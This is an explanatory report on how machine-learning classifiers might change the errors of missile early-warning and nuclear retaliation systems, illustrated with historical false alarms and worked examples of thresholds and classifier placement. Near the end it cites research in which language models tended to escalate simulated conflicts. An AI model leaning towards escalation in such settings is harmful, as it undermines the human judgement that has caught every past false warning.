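# How machine learning classifiers change errors in automated warning and retaliation

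## Warning of attack, automated response and two kinds of error

Attack warning systems are networks of sensors, computers and people that watch for incoming missiles and aircraft and report them to commanders in time for a response. States with nuclear weapons use them to learn whether a nuclear attack has begun. Other armed forces run smaller ones to protect ships, bases and cities. For most of these systems' history, engineers wrote the rules the software used to tell a rocket plume from, say, sun glare, and chose the signal level that would trigger an alert.

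Machine learning replaces part of that manual work. A learned classifier is a program that derives its rule for sorting inputs from examples labelled by people, such as infrared recordings marked as missiles or as something else. Outsiders can't easily tell how widely nuclear warning systems use such programs. After a workshop of specialists, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that parts of nuclear command systems already use artificial intelligence, mainly for early warning and signal processing. However, "artificial intelligence" may include much besides learned classifiers.

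### From a patch of heat to a decision

Much of the American warning system is public knowledge, so an American example is easiest to follow. Suppose a patch of heat appears over central Russia. The Space-Based Infrared System, a constellation of satellites with infrared sensors, would probably register it first. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), these satellites detect the plume of a large rocket almost at once and send the data to ground stations. The stations forward it to three command centres: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian organisation for aerospace warning; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon.

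At this point nobody knows whether the heat comes from a missile. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM manual that divides the remaining work into detection, discrimination and notification. STRATCOM may have replaced the manual since, but the division is still useful. Detection means picking out a launch from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and satellites already in orbit. Discrimination means using information such as the launch site and heading to work out whether the launch threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. A Russian rocket carrying a weather satellite should be identified as a real launch during detection and as harmless during discrimination. Notification means sending the results to the command centres.

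*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that software first generates an alert when the processed data exceed preset thresholds, for instance for the strength of a heat source. People then check for a false alarm, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress. Analysts interpret the data and weigh them against the international situation, a second kind of sensor has to confirm the event, and officers convene a conference to which other intelligence can contribute.

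The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes dual phenomenology, the requirement that two sources working on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, both indicate an attack. The reasoning is that whatever fools an infrared sensor is unlikely to fool a radar at the same moment.

If the warning is not dismissed, increasingly senior officials join the conference, and eventually the president does too. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to Knight-Boyle, the Pentagon could turn that order into a coded message within about a minute, and missiles in silos could launch two minutes after their crews receive it. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles in flight.

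The judgements along this chain require different kinds of knowledge. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to decide whether the launch is a genuine threat. An infrared recording of a test launch might look much the same as one of an opening attack.

### What each error costs

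A false positive, or false alarm, is a report of an attack or a missile when there is none. A false negative, or missed attack, is a real attack or missile that the system does not report. When the crews who handle regional warning make these errors, the STRATCOM manual calls the first a "false report" and the second a "mission failure".

Lowering the threshold of a given detector lets it catch fainter rockets but also makes it mistake sunlight for a rocket more often. Raising it has the opposite effect. According to the manual, the rate of mistaken reports is adjustable, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated". To reduce both errors at once, engineers have to distinguish missiles from everything else more accurately, either with new sensors or with a better rule, which a learned classifier might provide.

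The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the manual contains two opposite policies. Warning of a nuclear attack on North America must be unambiguous. For shorter-range missiles in a regional war, commanders use a strategy they call "assured" warning, in which they want the fastest possible report and accept that more reports will be false. This seems reasonable, because soldiers lose only a few minutes if they run to a shelter for nothing but may die if they get no warning. Hayes also notes that the same satellites and ground stations feed both kinds of warning, so a fault in the shared equipment could affect both.

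The policy can also change with circumstances. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system has to take two actions to release a missile report, which guards against slips. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce that to one. This makes reporting slightly faster, but at a time when a false report would probably do the most harm.

In air defence the consequences of error are different again, because a report can lead directly to a shot. A false positive may waste a scarce interceptor or bring down a friendly aircraft or an airliner. A false negative lets a missile reach the ship or the city. Either error can be terrible, but the harm need not spread beyond the people in the target area or on board the aircraft.

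In the worst case that Chambers and colleagues describe, the United States mistakenly believes that a massive Russian attack is under way and launches its land-based missiles at Russia. They consider this extremely unlikely, and note that people have recognised every past false warning as false before the president had to decide how to respond. In 1983, Soviet satellites also gave a false warning that American missiles had been launched.

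A missed nuclear attack could destroy a country's silos and bomber bases, and perhaps kill its leaders, before anyone had given an order. The United States could probably still retaliate, since its submarines on patrol are very hard to find and would survive. For a country with a large force at sea, a false negative is therefore less frightening than a false positive. Countries that keep a small arsenal at a few known sites have more reason to fear a miss and to set their thresholds low.

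Some false alarms come from mistakes in issuing the alert rather than from sensors, and a better classifier cannot prevent them. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent a missile alert to phones across the state, although the military had detected no missile. Knight-Boyle recounts that the agency took 38 minutes to correct it by text message.

### Launch on warning

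A false alarm of nuclear attack becomes evident within about half an hour, because no warheads explode. It causes a catastrophe only if somebody responds before then.

Launch on warning is the practice of firing a state's missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads arrive, so that the attack cannot destroy the missiles on the ground. American officials also speak of "launch under attack", and writers do not use the two terms consistently. The idea is about as old as long-range missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out in 1959 that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would leave time to launch American missiles. The first American radars for this purpose gave about fifteen minutes' notice.

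Satellites have lengthened the warning time, though not by much. In a separate note on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile would take around 30 minutes to arrive from Russia and perhaps half as long from a submarine near the American coast. In that time, the military has to detect and assess the attack, hold the conference and transmit orders. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

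The second check in dual phenomenology may come too late to inform the president's decision. Ground radars would detect a missile from Russia only about ten minutes after launch, according to Knight-Boyle, but the first notification could reach the president within minutes of launch. A president under time pressure might therefore decide based on the infrared data alone.

Experts disagree about how strong that pressure is. Chambers and colleagues stress that American policy has long been not to rely on launch on warning, that a president can always wait, and that the submarines make waiting tolerable. Critics such as William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina reply that American nuclear policy steers a president towards launching, because missiles left in their silos would be lost. The two sides disagree less about how much time a president would have than about how a president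 would act in that time. The historical record cannot settle that question, since no false warning has yet got as far as a president's decision to launch.

### The always-never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver named the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book about civilian control of American nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never work otherwise, but measures that strengthen one side can weaken the other. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes "always/never" as a strict requirement on American command systems today.

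In his testimony to a Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) gives the example of pre-delegation. If a president gives lower-ranking officers launch authority in advance, an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president. This makes "always" more secure but "never" less so, because more people could launch without permission or in confusion. Coded locks on warheads have the opposite effect, since they stop a thief but would also stop a loyal crew that could not get the code.

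Automated retaliation is, in effect, pre-delegation to a machine. It would serve "always" very well, because a computer that launches on its own will answer an attack even if every leader is dead or hesitating. An article in War on the Rocks argues that delegating the launch to a computer also makes the threat more believable, because it commits leaders to retaliate. Against this, the article cites several Cold War occasions when warning systems falsely indicated an attack. Automation shifts the risk from retaliation failing when it is warranted to retaliation occurring when it is not.

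What "never" covers is also complicated. The locks, codes and two-person procedures on American weapons guard against accident and theft, and Knight-Boyle judges the chance of a launch without a president's order to be extremely low. None of these safeguards helps if the president gives a valid order because of a false warning. For now, several people could catch such an error before it does any harm. Under a fully automated response, the false positive would set off the launch without anyone having a chance to stop it.

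Feaver told the senators that a system with no human element in the launch sequence had been possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had understood that building one would be "foolhardy in the extreme". People have still proposed automating retaliation.

### Three degrees of automation

Automation comes in degrees that have very different consequences. At the lowest degree, software filters sensor readings down to a short list of events for an operator to examine, for instance by comparing satellite detections with radar tracks and dropping those that do not match. At the next degree, software advises by classifying an event or listing possible responses, and a person decides what to do. At the highest degree, software starts a response, and people can at most interrupt it.

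Air defence already includes examples of the highest degree of automation. Incoming missiles may be only seconds away, so some ships' guns, such as the American Phalanx, can fire at them on their own once the crew has switched the guns to automatic.

The public evidence on nuclear systems concerns filtering and advice. Saltini and colleagues list software that assesses threats from combined sensor data, and programs at STRATCOM and NORAD that show leaders who are short of time their options and the consequences of each. They state that none of these systems makes launch decisions by itself. They also acknowledge that much of the subject is secret and that they inferred parts of their account.

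Official policy also supports human control. In a May 2026 report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over that decision. These are statements of intent, and Cortino and Murphy find no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also finds that states have no shared understanding of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "human control".

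A promise to keep a person in the decision does not restrict the software that filters events. An operator with the final say can still judge only the events that the software passes on, and may never learn about the ones it discarded. A classifier's errors therefore matter even where machines have no part in ordering a launch.

A warning system's error profile includes how many errors it makes, the conditions under which it makes them, and whether they tend to occur together. The case for adopting learned classifiers in warning would be fairly easy to make if they made the same mistakes as older software, only less often. But a rule that a program has learned from examples may fail in places where the engineers who wrote the old rules would never have thought to look. Does a learned classifier change only the number of errors or also their kind, and could anyone tell the difference before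 a real alarm?

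## How threshold-based warning works and how it has failed

In threshold-based warning, people write the rule for recognising a missile and set the signal level required for a report. A sensor detects a signal, such as infrared light from a patch of ground or a radar echo, and software checks whether its strength exceeds that level. If it does, the software compares the event with a written description of a launch, which might cover how bright a rocket plume is, how long it burns and how it moves. Events that pass both checks go to an operator.

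American satellites worked in roughly this way by 1980, when two senators investigated a run of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that the system compared the infrared signature of each event with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Various things in the atmosphere and on the ground have similar signatures, so a system sensitive enough to catch every launch also picks up many of them. The senators describe balancing sensitivity against false alarms as a continuing problem.

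*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) classes rules of this kind as "first wave" artificial intelligence, in which experts write if-then instructions for a machine to follow. Armed forces have used such systems in nuclear operations for decades. These systems can be very reliable in predictable settings, but they often do badly in novel ones because they can only follow the rules they have.

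### Moving the threshold

A made-up example shows how the two kinds of error depend on each other. Suppose a sensor gives every event a brightness score. Background events, such as sunlit clouds, score 0 on average, and real launches score 3 on average. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Most background events score between −1 and 1 and most launches between 2 and 4, but the curves overlap, so a score of 1.5 could come from a bright cloud or a faint rocket.

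| Software reports every score above | Share of background events reported (false positives) | Share of launches not reported (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 cuts false alarms more than a hundredfold but leaves half of all launches unreported. If the sensor records 10,000 background events a day, a threshold of 2 produces about 230 false reports daily, which is probably too many for a crew to take seriously. A better sensor would move the curves apart. If launches scored 6 on average, a threshold of 3 would miss only 0.13% of launches and falsely report only 0.13% of background events.

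Real events have several measurable properties, such as brightness, duration and movement. The standard way to combine them into one number is the likelihood-ratio test. The software calculates how probable the measurements would be if the event were a launch, divides that by how probable they would be if it were background, and reports the event if the ratio exceeds a chosen cut-off. In the example above, the ratio is 1 for a score of 1.5, about 4.5 for a score of 2 and about 90 for a score of 3. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other rule using the same measurements misses fewer launches at the same rate of false alarms.

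This guarantee holds only if the engineers have drawn both curves correctly. They can draw the background curve from years of recordings, although it will leave out anything that did not happen in those years. The launch curve is harder to draw because it has to come from an adversary's tests and from physical models. If some rare kind of sunlight is missing from the background curve, the test may assign it a very large ratio and report a launch with high confidence.

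The background on a radar also keeps changing. Rain, waves and the northern lights all return echoes, so a threshold that works on a clear day would fill the screen with false alarms in a storm. Constant-false-alarm-rate detection recalculates the threshold for each small cell of the radar's view. The software averages the echoes in the neighbouring cells and multiplies the average by a fixed number to get the threshold. For simple radar noise, a multiplier of about 14 gives roughly one false alarm per million cells.

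Suppose the neighbouring cells average 10 units in clear weather, so the threshold is 140. An object that returns 300 units is well above the threshold and is detected. If rain raises the average to 40, the threshold rises to 560 and the same object is missed. The false alarm rate stays constant, but the method misses more objects. It also goes wrong when the background in the neighbouring cells differs from that in the cell being tested, for instance at the edge of a rainstorm.

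### What the American manual requires

The STRATCOM manual on missile warning, Strategic Instruction 534-16, applies the same trade-off to people and procedures as well as sensors. According to Hayes, each stage (detection, discrimination and notification) has its own balance between doing the job and producing anomalous reports, which no setting can eliminate.

"Assured" warning in a regional war differs from "unambiguous" strategic warning of an attack on North America largely in the order of the steps. In a regional war, the unit that detects a launch immediately sends out the expected time and area of impact, and the Missile Warning Center then works out whether the event was real. A unit that has sent a false report has to cancel it straight away. Strategic warning can't safely work like this, because a president might act on the first report before anyone cancelled it.

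Hayes is sceptical of how often the manual requires "unambiguous" information. Information in a real crisis is usually degraded, and he thinks designing a system to assume otherwise is likely to mislead. The overlapping curves support his point, because ordering that information be unambiguous does not remove the overlap. In practice, the order seems to mean setting a high threshold and requiring confirmation, both of which make it more likely that a real attack is reported late or not at all.

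For the theatre system, the manual also sets a standard called stereo coverage, which means that two satellites watch the same area from different angles. If both see a rocket plume, their lines of sight should cross at it. A flash of sunlight reflected off a cloud depends on the angle between the sun, the cloud and the satellite, so a second satellite elsewhere will probably not see it. The satellites get the top readiness rating for a region, "green", only when they have stereo coverage of all of it. Stereo coverage is a weaker check than dual phenomenology, because both satellites measure infrared light and would both detect anything hot.

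The theatre system's two-action release protects against a slip of the hand but not a mistaken judgement, because the same person performs both actions, for instance by pressing the release button twice. When a site commander relaxes this requirement in a crisis, the threshold and the description of a launch do not change.

The manual also covers equipment faults. If a fault is producing false reports, the crew may have to switch off the outgoing link until someone repairs it. This stops the false reports, but the link also can't carry a warning about any real missile the unit detects in the meantime.

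### How often the alarms went off

American command posts held a missile display conference whenever the sensors showed something that needed evaluation, so official counts of these conferences give some idea of how much ambiguous data the system produced. Hart and Goldwater report 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. All of these followed a change to the sensors or the detection of a real physical event that posed no threat. Crews called another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 because an event might have threatened North America.

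The senators list four occasions in those eighteen months when officers moved on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had ever convened the final stage, a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

The four serious cases had different causes: a falling piece of a rocket, a training tape, a real Soviet exercise and a broken chip. Only the first involved a sensor system mistaking a harmless object for a missile, which is the kind of error a better classifier should reduce. The better-known alarms from other years had similarly varied causes.

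### Errors of classification

In October 1960 the new American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures in automated systems, the radar had mistaken the rising moon for a Soviet missile. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so an echo from it takes more than two and a half seconds to return. Software not designed for such a delay can match the echo to a later pulse and calculate a far shorter distance. In the usual account, officers doubted the alarm partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

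A better rule would have prevented this alarm. The engineers could have written one without machine learning if they had anticipated the problem, because astronomers can predict the moon's position to the second.

The alarm of 3 October 1979 was a harder case. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) gives a first-hand account. The Pentagon's command centre rang William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, at four in the morning to include him in a conference. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in the defence secretary but held back, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

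The object was a used rocket body in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth. It resembled an incoming warhead much more than the moon does, because it moved fast and returned a similar echo. A classifier trained on many examples of falling debris, or a more accurate catalogue of objects in orbit, might have distinguished it from a warhead. Better classification probably had a better chance of preventing this alarm than any other American alarm in this period.

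The best-known classification error occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when the Oko satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker that received the satellite data. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the probable cause. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, viewed the missile fields in Montana at a grazing angle, almost along the edge of the Earth. The designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the unwanted sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could fall into line. High clouds could then act as mirrors, sending the sensor many times more light than ordinary, scattered reflection would. The system counted reflections from different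 clouds as separate launches.

The software gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. According to a case study by the research institute Chatham House, this made Petrov more suspicious, because he did not think such a high rating was technically possible under those conditions. He also doubted the alarm because no radar or telescope had confirmed the missiles, the satellites were new and had a record of faults, and he did not believe that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds that it was false at 50/50.

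A better classifier could in principle have prevented the 1983 alarm, because the light from a mirror-like reflection probably differed from a rocket's in ways that a more careful rule could use. The reflection, for example, would presumably not follow the path of a climbing rocket. But a learned classifier would have needed recordings of the effect or something similar, and the Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year. A classifier trained only on ordinary cloud might have made the same mistake as the engineers.

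According to Forden and colleagues, the main remedy was to add a second viewing angle. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently dedicated a satellite to watching the same fields from a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic. Its angle was different enough that at least one satellite would always be free of reflections. Engineers also changed the software to filter out the reflections. By 2000 the Russians had more than fifteen years of recordings of natural phenomena, which Forden and colleagues thought would help in designing later systems. Training a classifier would also require such an archive.

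### Errors of hardware and data handling

Other alarms involved no misclassified object. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, reports a seven-minute conference in June 1978 that ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in the system serving the PARCS radar. Officers had doubted the alarm from the start. PARCS came near the end of the warning sequence, so the other sensors should have detected a real missile first.

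*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an explanation of the 9 November 1979 alarm that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, had written for President Carter. Somebody had accidentally fed a test scenario of a mass attack into NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. As designed, the display passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Air defence fighters took off, and so did the president's flying command post.

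Officers at two other command posts noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no missiles. Brown writes that the conference judged the threat false in less than six minutes. According to a headline on the National Security Archive's page about the episode, however, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an attack was under way, which seems to conflict with Brown's account.

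Better classification of sensor data would have made no difference here, because the sensors and their software were right. A classifier given the test data would probably have classified it as an attack, since people had written the scenario to look like one. NORAD responded by building a separate test centre to keep tests away from the live system. The centre cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

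Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment caused a false warning. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 in the morning, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

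According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault and reproduced the fault. Strategic Air Command again received signs of an attack and again sent its bomber crews to their aircraft.

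The chip came after all the analysis of sensor data, so a perfect classifier would not have stopped the false message. NORAD addressed the problem with ordinary changes. It gave test messages a different format, added a program to check that outgoing messages matched the data behind them, and installed a screen showing what it was sending to everyone else. Before June 1980, its staff could not see those outgoing messages.

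Officials disagreed about how dangerous these failures had been. The senators insisted that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly at every step. In a 1980 memo quoted by *Time*, Brown similarly told Carter that the automated parts of the system would occasionally give misleading indications but that nobody would take irreversible action on ambiguous computer data. But Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and noted that the faulty chip had cost 46 cents (Bowsher 1985, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

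The crews handled the false data well, but Senators Hart and Goldwater observed some confusion after everyone had agreed that the data were false. They ask whether the same crews would have recognised a real attack if stray data had arrived just before it. Such confusion can make a false negative more likely after a false positive. The two curves do not capture this effect because they treat every event separately.

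### Real rockets and mistaken conclusions

A warning system can also identify a rocket correctly and still cause a false alarm about an attack. On 15 March 1980 (the evening of the 14th in Washington), a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included four missile launches. NORAD's software calculated a "fan" for each missile, the range of places where it might come down. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom 1980), one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and officers convened a conference. The launches were not unusual. The software had misjudged where one missile might land from the early part of its flight, and a few more minutes of tracking would presumably have corrected the error. A better trajectory estimate might have avoided the conference, but being better at recognizing missiles would not have helped.

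In January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket, a Black Brant, from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw a real rocket whose flight resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine, and the alert reportedly reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Continued tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but according to most accounts the notice never reached the radar crews.

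Chatham House concludes that states need to share information even when relations are good, as they were in 1995. That seems right. A classifier might have detected small differences between a research rocket and a Trident missile if it had been trained on examples of both. But the most important fact was in a letter, so a classifier working from radar data would not have had it.

### What people could know about these systems

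Investigators could usually trace a false alarm to its cause, even if it took a while. They found the faulty chip by recreating the fault. Forden and colleagues used the geometry of the satellite's orbit to explain the 1983 reflection, although they present the explanation as their best guess. Their reconstruction concerns the view from a single satellite, which doesn't fit neatly with Chatham House's account that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and their readings matched the warning. Once engineers had a cause, they could write an exception into the rule and test whether it worked.

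GAO considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but it expected that sensors could again mistakenly indicate a launch, because no system can cover every exception. Four years later, Bowsher reported that NORAD had dealt with the specific faults but that false events "have not stopped".

People had written the warning system, but that did not mean they understood all of it. By 1981 NORAD had 84 warning computers running more than 10 million software instructions. According to Bowsher, they processed data differently from the computers at the other three command posts, so two posts could reach different assessments from identical inputs. The Air Force had known of this problem since 1980, but about half of the differences remained in 1985.

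The error rates were only partly known. NORAD counted its conferences carefully, but before June 1980 it kept no record of false data from computers and communications equipment, and its spokesmen could only estimate two or three cases a year. Tests and foreign launches showed how well the sensors detected single rockets, but nobody could measure the rate of missed attacks because there had never been a real attack.

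Even an accurate count of false alarms was not enough to estimate the probability of an accidental war. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's figures to estimate that, if both sides were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack had about a 50% chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis. Other assumptions give a much lower probability. If one serious false alarm happens each year, commanders always wait for a second kind of sensor to agree, and the sensors err independently, then a second false alarm would follow within half an hour of the first only about once in 17,500 years. The difference comes mostly from the assumptions about commanders and the independence of sensors, and the counts provide little evidence on either.

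The public knows less about today's systems than about those of 1980. Hayes reports that crews at the American satellite ground station in Colorado typically see between six and twenty missiles on a quiet shift, and that recent wars have involved hundreds in a day. He found no current public figures for how many events crews detect and dismiss. In the version of the manual that STRATCOM released, the ten measures used to judge theatre warning are blacked out. STRATCOM presumably has good records of its false reports, but outsiders don't know the old rules' error rate, so they have no baseline for judging whether a learned classifier makes fewer errors.

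## What a learned classifier does in a warning chain

A learned classifier does the same job as a written rule. It turns measurements of an event into a number, and software reports the event if the number is high enough. Engineers create the classifier by running a program that adjusts a formula until it sorts labelled examples well, rather than by writing the rule themselves.

### Fitting a rule to examples

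The process starts with labelled tracks. A track is a series of sensor readings that software has linked because they seem to come from one object. People label each track as a missile or as something else, usually once the object's identity is clear. Engineers then choose features, the measurements the classifier will use. The filter for false tracks that Northrop Grumman developed for the US Space Force uses characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude, according to the trade publication C4ISRNET.

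Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, call this traditional machine learning, in which experts select the features. Deep learning uses neural networks, which pass the data through many layers of arithmetic. These networks can form their own features from raw data, such as the pixels of an infrared image.

The simplest classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first scores are useless. The training program uses a formula called the loss to measure how bad they are. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score the classifier gave the right answer. The loss is 0.01 if a real missile scores 0.99, 0.36 if it scores 0.7 and 2.3 if it scores 0.1, so confident mistakes count for much more than hesitant ones.

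After each example, the program changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For the simple classifier, the change is a small constant times the feature's value times the label minus the score. The label is 1 for missiles and 0 for everything else. If a missile and a cloud both scored 0.2, the differences are 0.8 and -0.2, so with the same feature values the missile changes the weights four times as much, in the opposite direction. The program goes through the examples repeatedly until the average loss stops falling. Engineers then freeze the weights and test the classifier on tracks they held back from training.

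People still choose the training examples and decide how much each kind of error counts. If they weight a missed missile a hundred times as heavily as a false alarm, the classifier will give doubtful tracks higher scores. They also set a threshold on the score, and moving it trades false positives against false negatives, just as moving a brightness threshold does.

With enough good examples, the learned rule comes close to the likelihood-ratio test without anyone having to draw the curves for missiles and background. It has the same weakness, though, because it doesn't account for anything missing from the examples.

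### One track, two rules

Suppose an infrared satellite follows a heat source for 85 seconds. Software estimates that the source is moving at 1.4 kilometres per second and has reached an altitude of 50 kilometres. These numbers and the rules that follow are invented.

A written rule might require a source to last at least 60 seconds, move at 1.5 kilometres per second or faster, and climb above 40 kilometres. If a track is too slow, the software drops it, and an engineer can find the reason in one line of code. If the object turns out to have been a slow missile, the engineer can lower the minimum speed to 1.3 kilometres per second.

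A learned rule for the same three features might look like this after training:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 85 | 0.03 | 2.55 |
| Speed (km per second) | 1.4 | 2 | 2.80 |
| Altitude (km) | 50 | 0.05 | 2.50 |
| Constant | | | −7.00 |
| Sum | | | 0.85 |

The formula 1/(1 + e^−sum) turns a sum of 0.85 into a score of 0.70. The software reports the track if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. The written rule rejected the track because it was slightly too slow, whereas the learned rule lets its duration and altitude make up for that. This is much of the appeal of learning, since real missiles can fall slightly outside the round-number limits in a written rule.

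The same flexibility can cause serious errors. A gas flare at an oil field might burn for ten minutes without moving or rising. The written rule would reject it for two reasons. The learned rule would multiply 600 seconds by 0.03 to get 18, subtract 7, and give the flare a score of 0.99998. This could happen unintentionally if older software had removed stationary heat sources from the archive before training. Among the remaining tracks, those that lasted longer would have been more likely to be missiles, and the formula would extend that pattern to cases that were missing from the training data.

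Engineers would probably notice such a crude mistake within a day. A neural network with millions of weights might make a similar mistake only on an odd combination of brightness, flicker and viewing angle that nobody thinks to test.

### Four places for a classifier

How a classifier changes the errors of a warning system depends on where in the chain engineers put it.

A filter removes tracks that look false from the output of existing software. It can't create new alarms, so any errors it adds are misses. If the existing software catches 99% of missiles and the filter keeps 99.5% of those, the whole chain catches 98.5%. According to C4ISRNET, Northrop Grumman's developers limit this risk by still showing the operator tracks that the software rates as unlikely to be missiles. This gives the operator a chance to catch a miss but saves them less work.

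The guarantee against new alarms holds only while the rest of the chain stays the same. Once engineers trust a filter, they have a reason to lower the detection threshold before it so that the system picks up fainter missiles, relying on the filter to remove the extra clutter. Some of that clutter will get through. More sensitive sensors also add clutter, and a Northrop Grumman director told C4ISRNET that they already produce more false tracks. A filter may therefore allow the system to be more sensitive without giving operators fewer alarms.

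A detector works earlier in the chain, on raw sensor readings, and looks for signals too weak to cross a fixed threshold. Cruise missiles are an obvious target because they give off far less infrared light than the plume of a ballistic missile, as Richter and Tom (2026) point out in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. A detector can find a faint object by combining several images. Suppose a missile is 1.5 standard deviations above the background in each of four images. A threshold of 3 will probably miss it in all four. Adding the readings along the missile's path quadruples the signal to 6 but only doubles the random noise, so the sum is 3 standard deviations above the background.

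Engineers can write such a method by hand if they know how the object moves. Richter and Tom describe a 2021 proposal by three Chinese researchers to combine several scans in this general way. A learned detector can also pick up patterns that nobody specified. This should reduce misses, but the detector may report a drifting glint that never crossed the threshold in any single image, a false alarm that no written rule would have raised. A sensor with a million pixels that takes an image every ten seconds produces about 8.6 billion readings a day, so even one error per billion readings would mean about nine false detections daily.

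A fusion model merges data from several sensors into one picture or one score. Suppose a track scores 0.8 on satellite data alone and 0.8 on radar data alone, and the threshold for a report is 0.9. If each sensor has to pass the threshold separately, the system sends no report. A fusion model might instead combine the scores as odds. If the training data contained equal numbers of missiles and false tracks, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the track is a missile. Multiplying the two sensors' odds gives 16 to 1, or a score of 0.94, so the model reports a missile.

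This calculation is correct if the two sensors err independently. If the same thing misled both, the second sensor added no information and the score should have stayed at 0.8. Fusion can also cause a miss. When a satellite clearly detects a missile that is still below the radar's horizon, a model that counts the lack of a radar detection as evidence against a missile may lower the score. People who receive only the merged score may not be able to tell which sensor it came from, a problem Richter and Tom raise about Chinese research.

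A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, would work with written reports instead of tracks. An analyst might use one to summarise the intelligence that arrived overnight. The model would not raise alarms itself, but it could leave out an important report, invent a detail or give a minor one too much weight, and so change how likely people think an attack is when an alarm comes. If a language model had compared incoming messages with radar tracks, it might have brought Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket to the attention of the Russian radar crews. But if it had left the notice out of a summary, the crews would still not have seen it, as happened in 1995.

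Some evidence suggests that language models' errors could lean towards escalation. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites research in which these models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. One suggested reason is that their training data contain more writing about escalation than about de-escalation. However, choosing moves in a wargame is a different task from summarising reports, so this is weak evidence about which way errors in a summary would lean.

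### Why learned errors differ in kind

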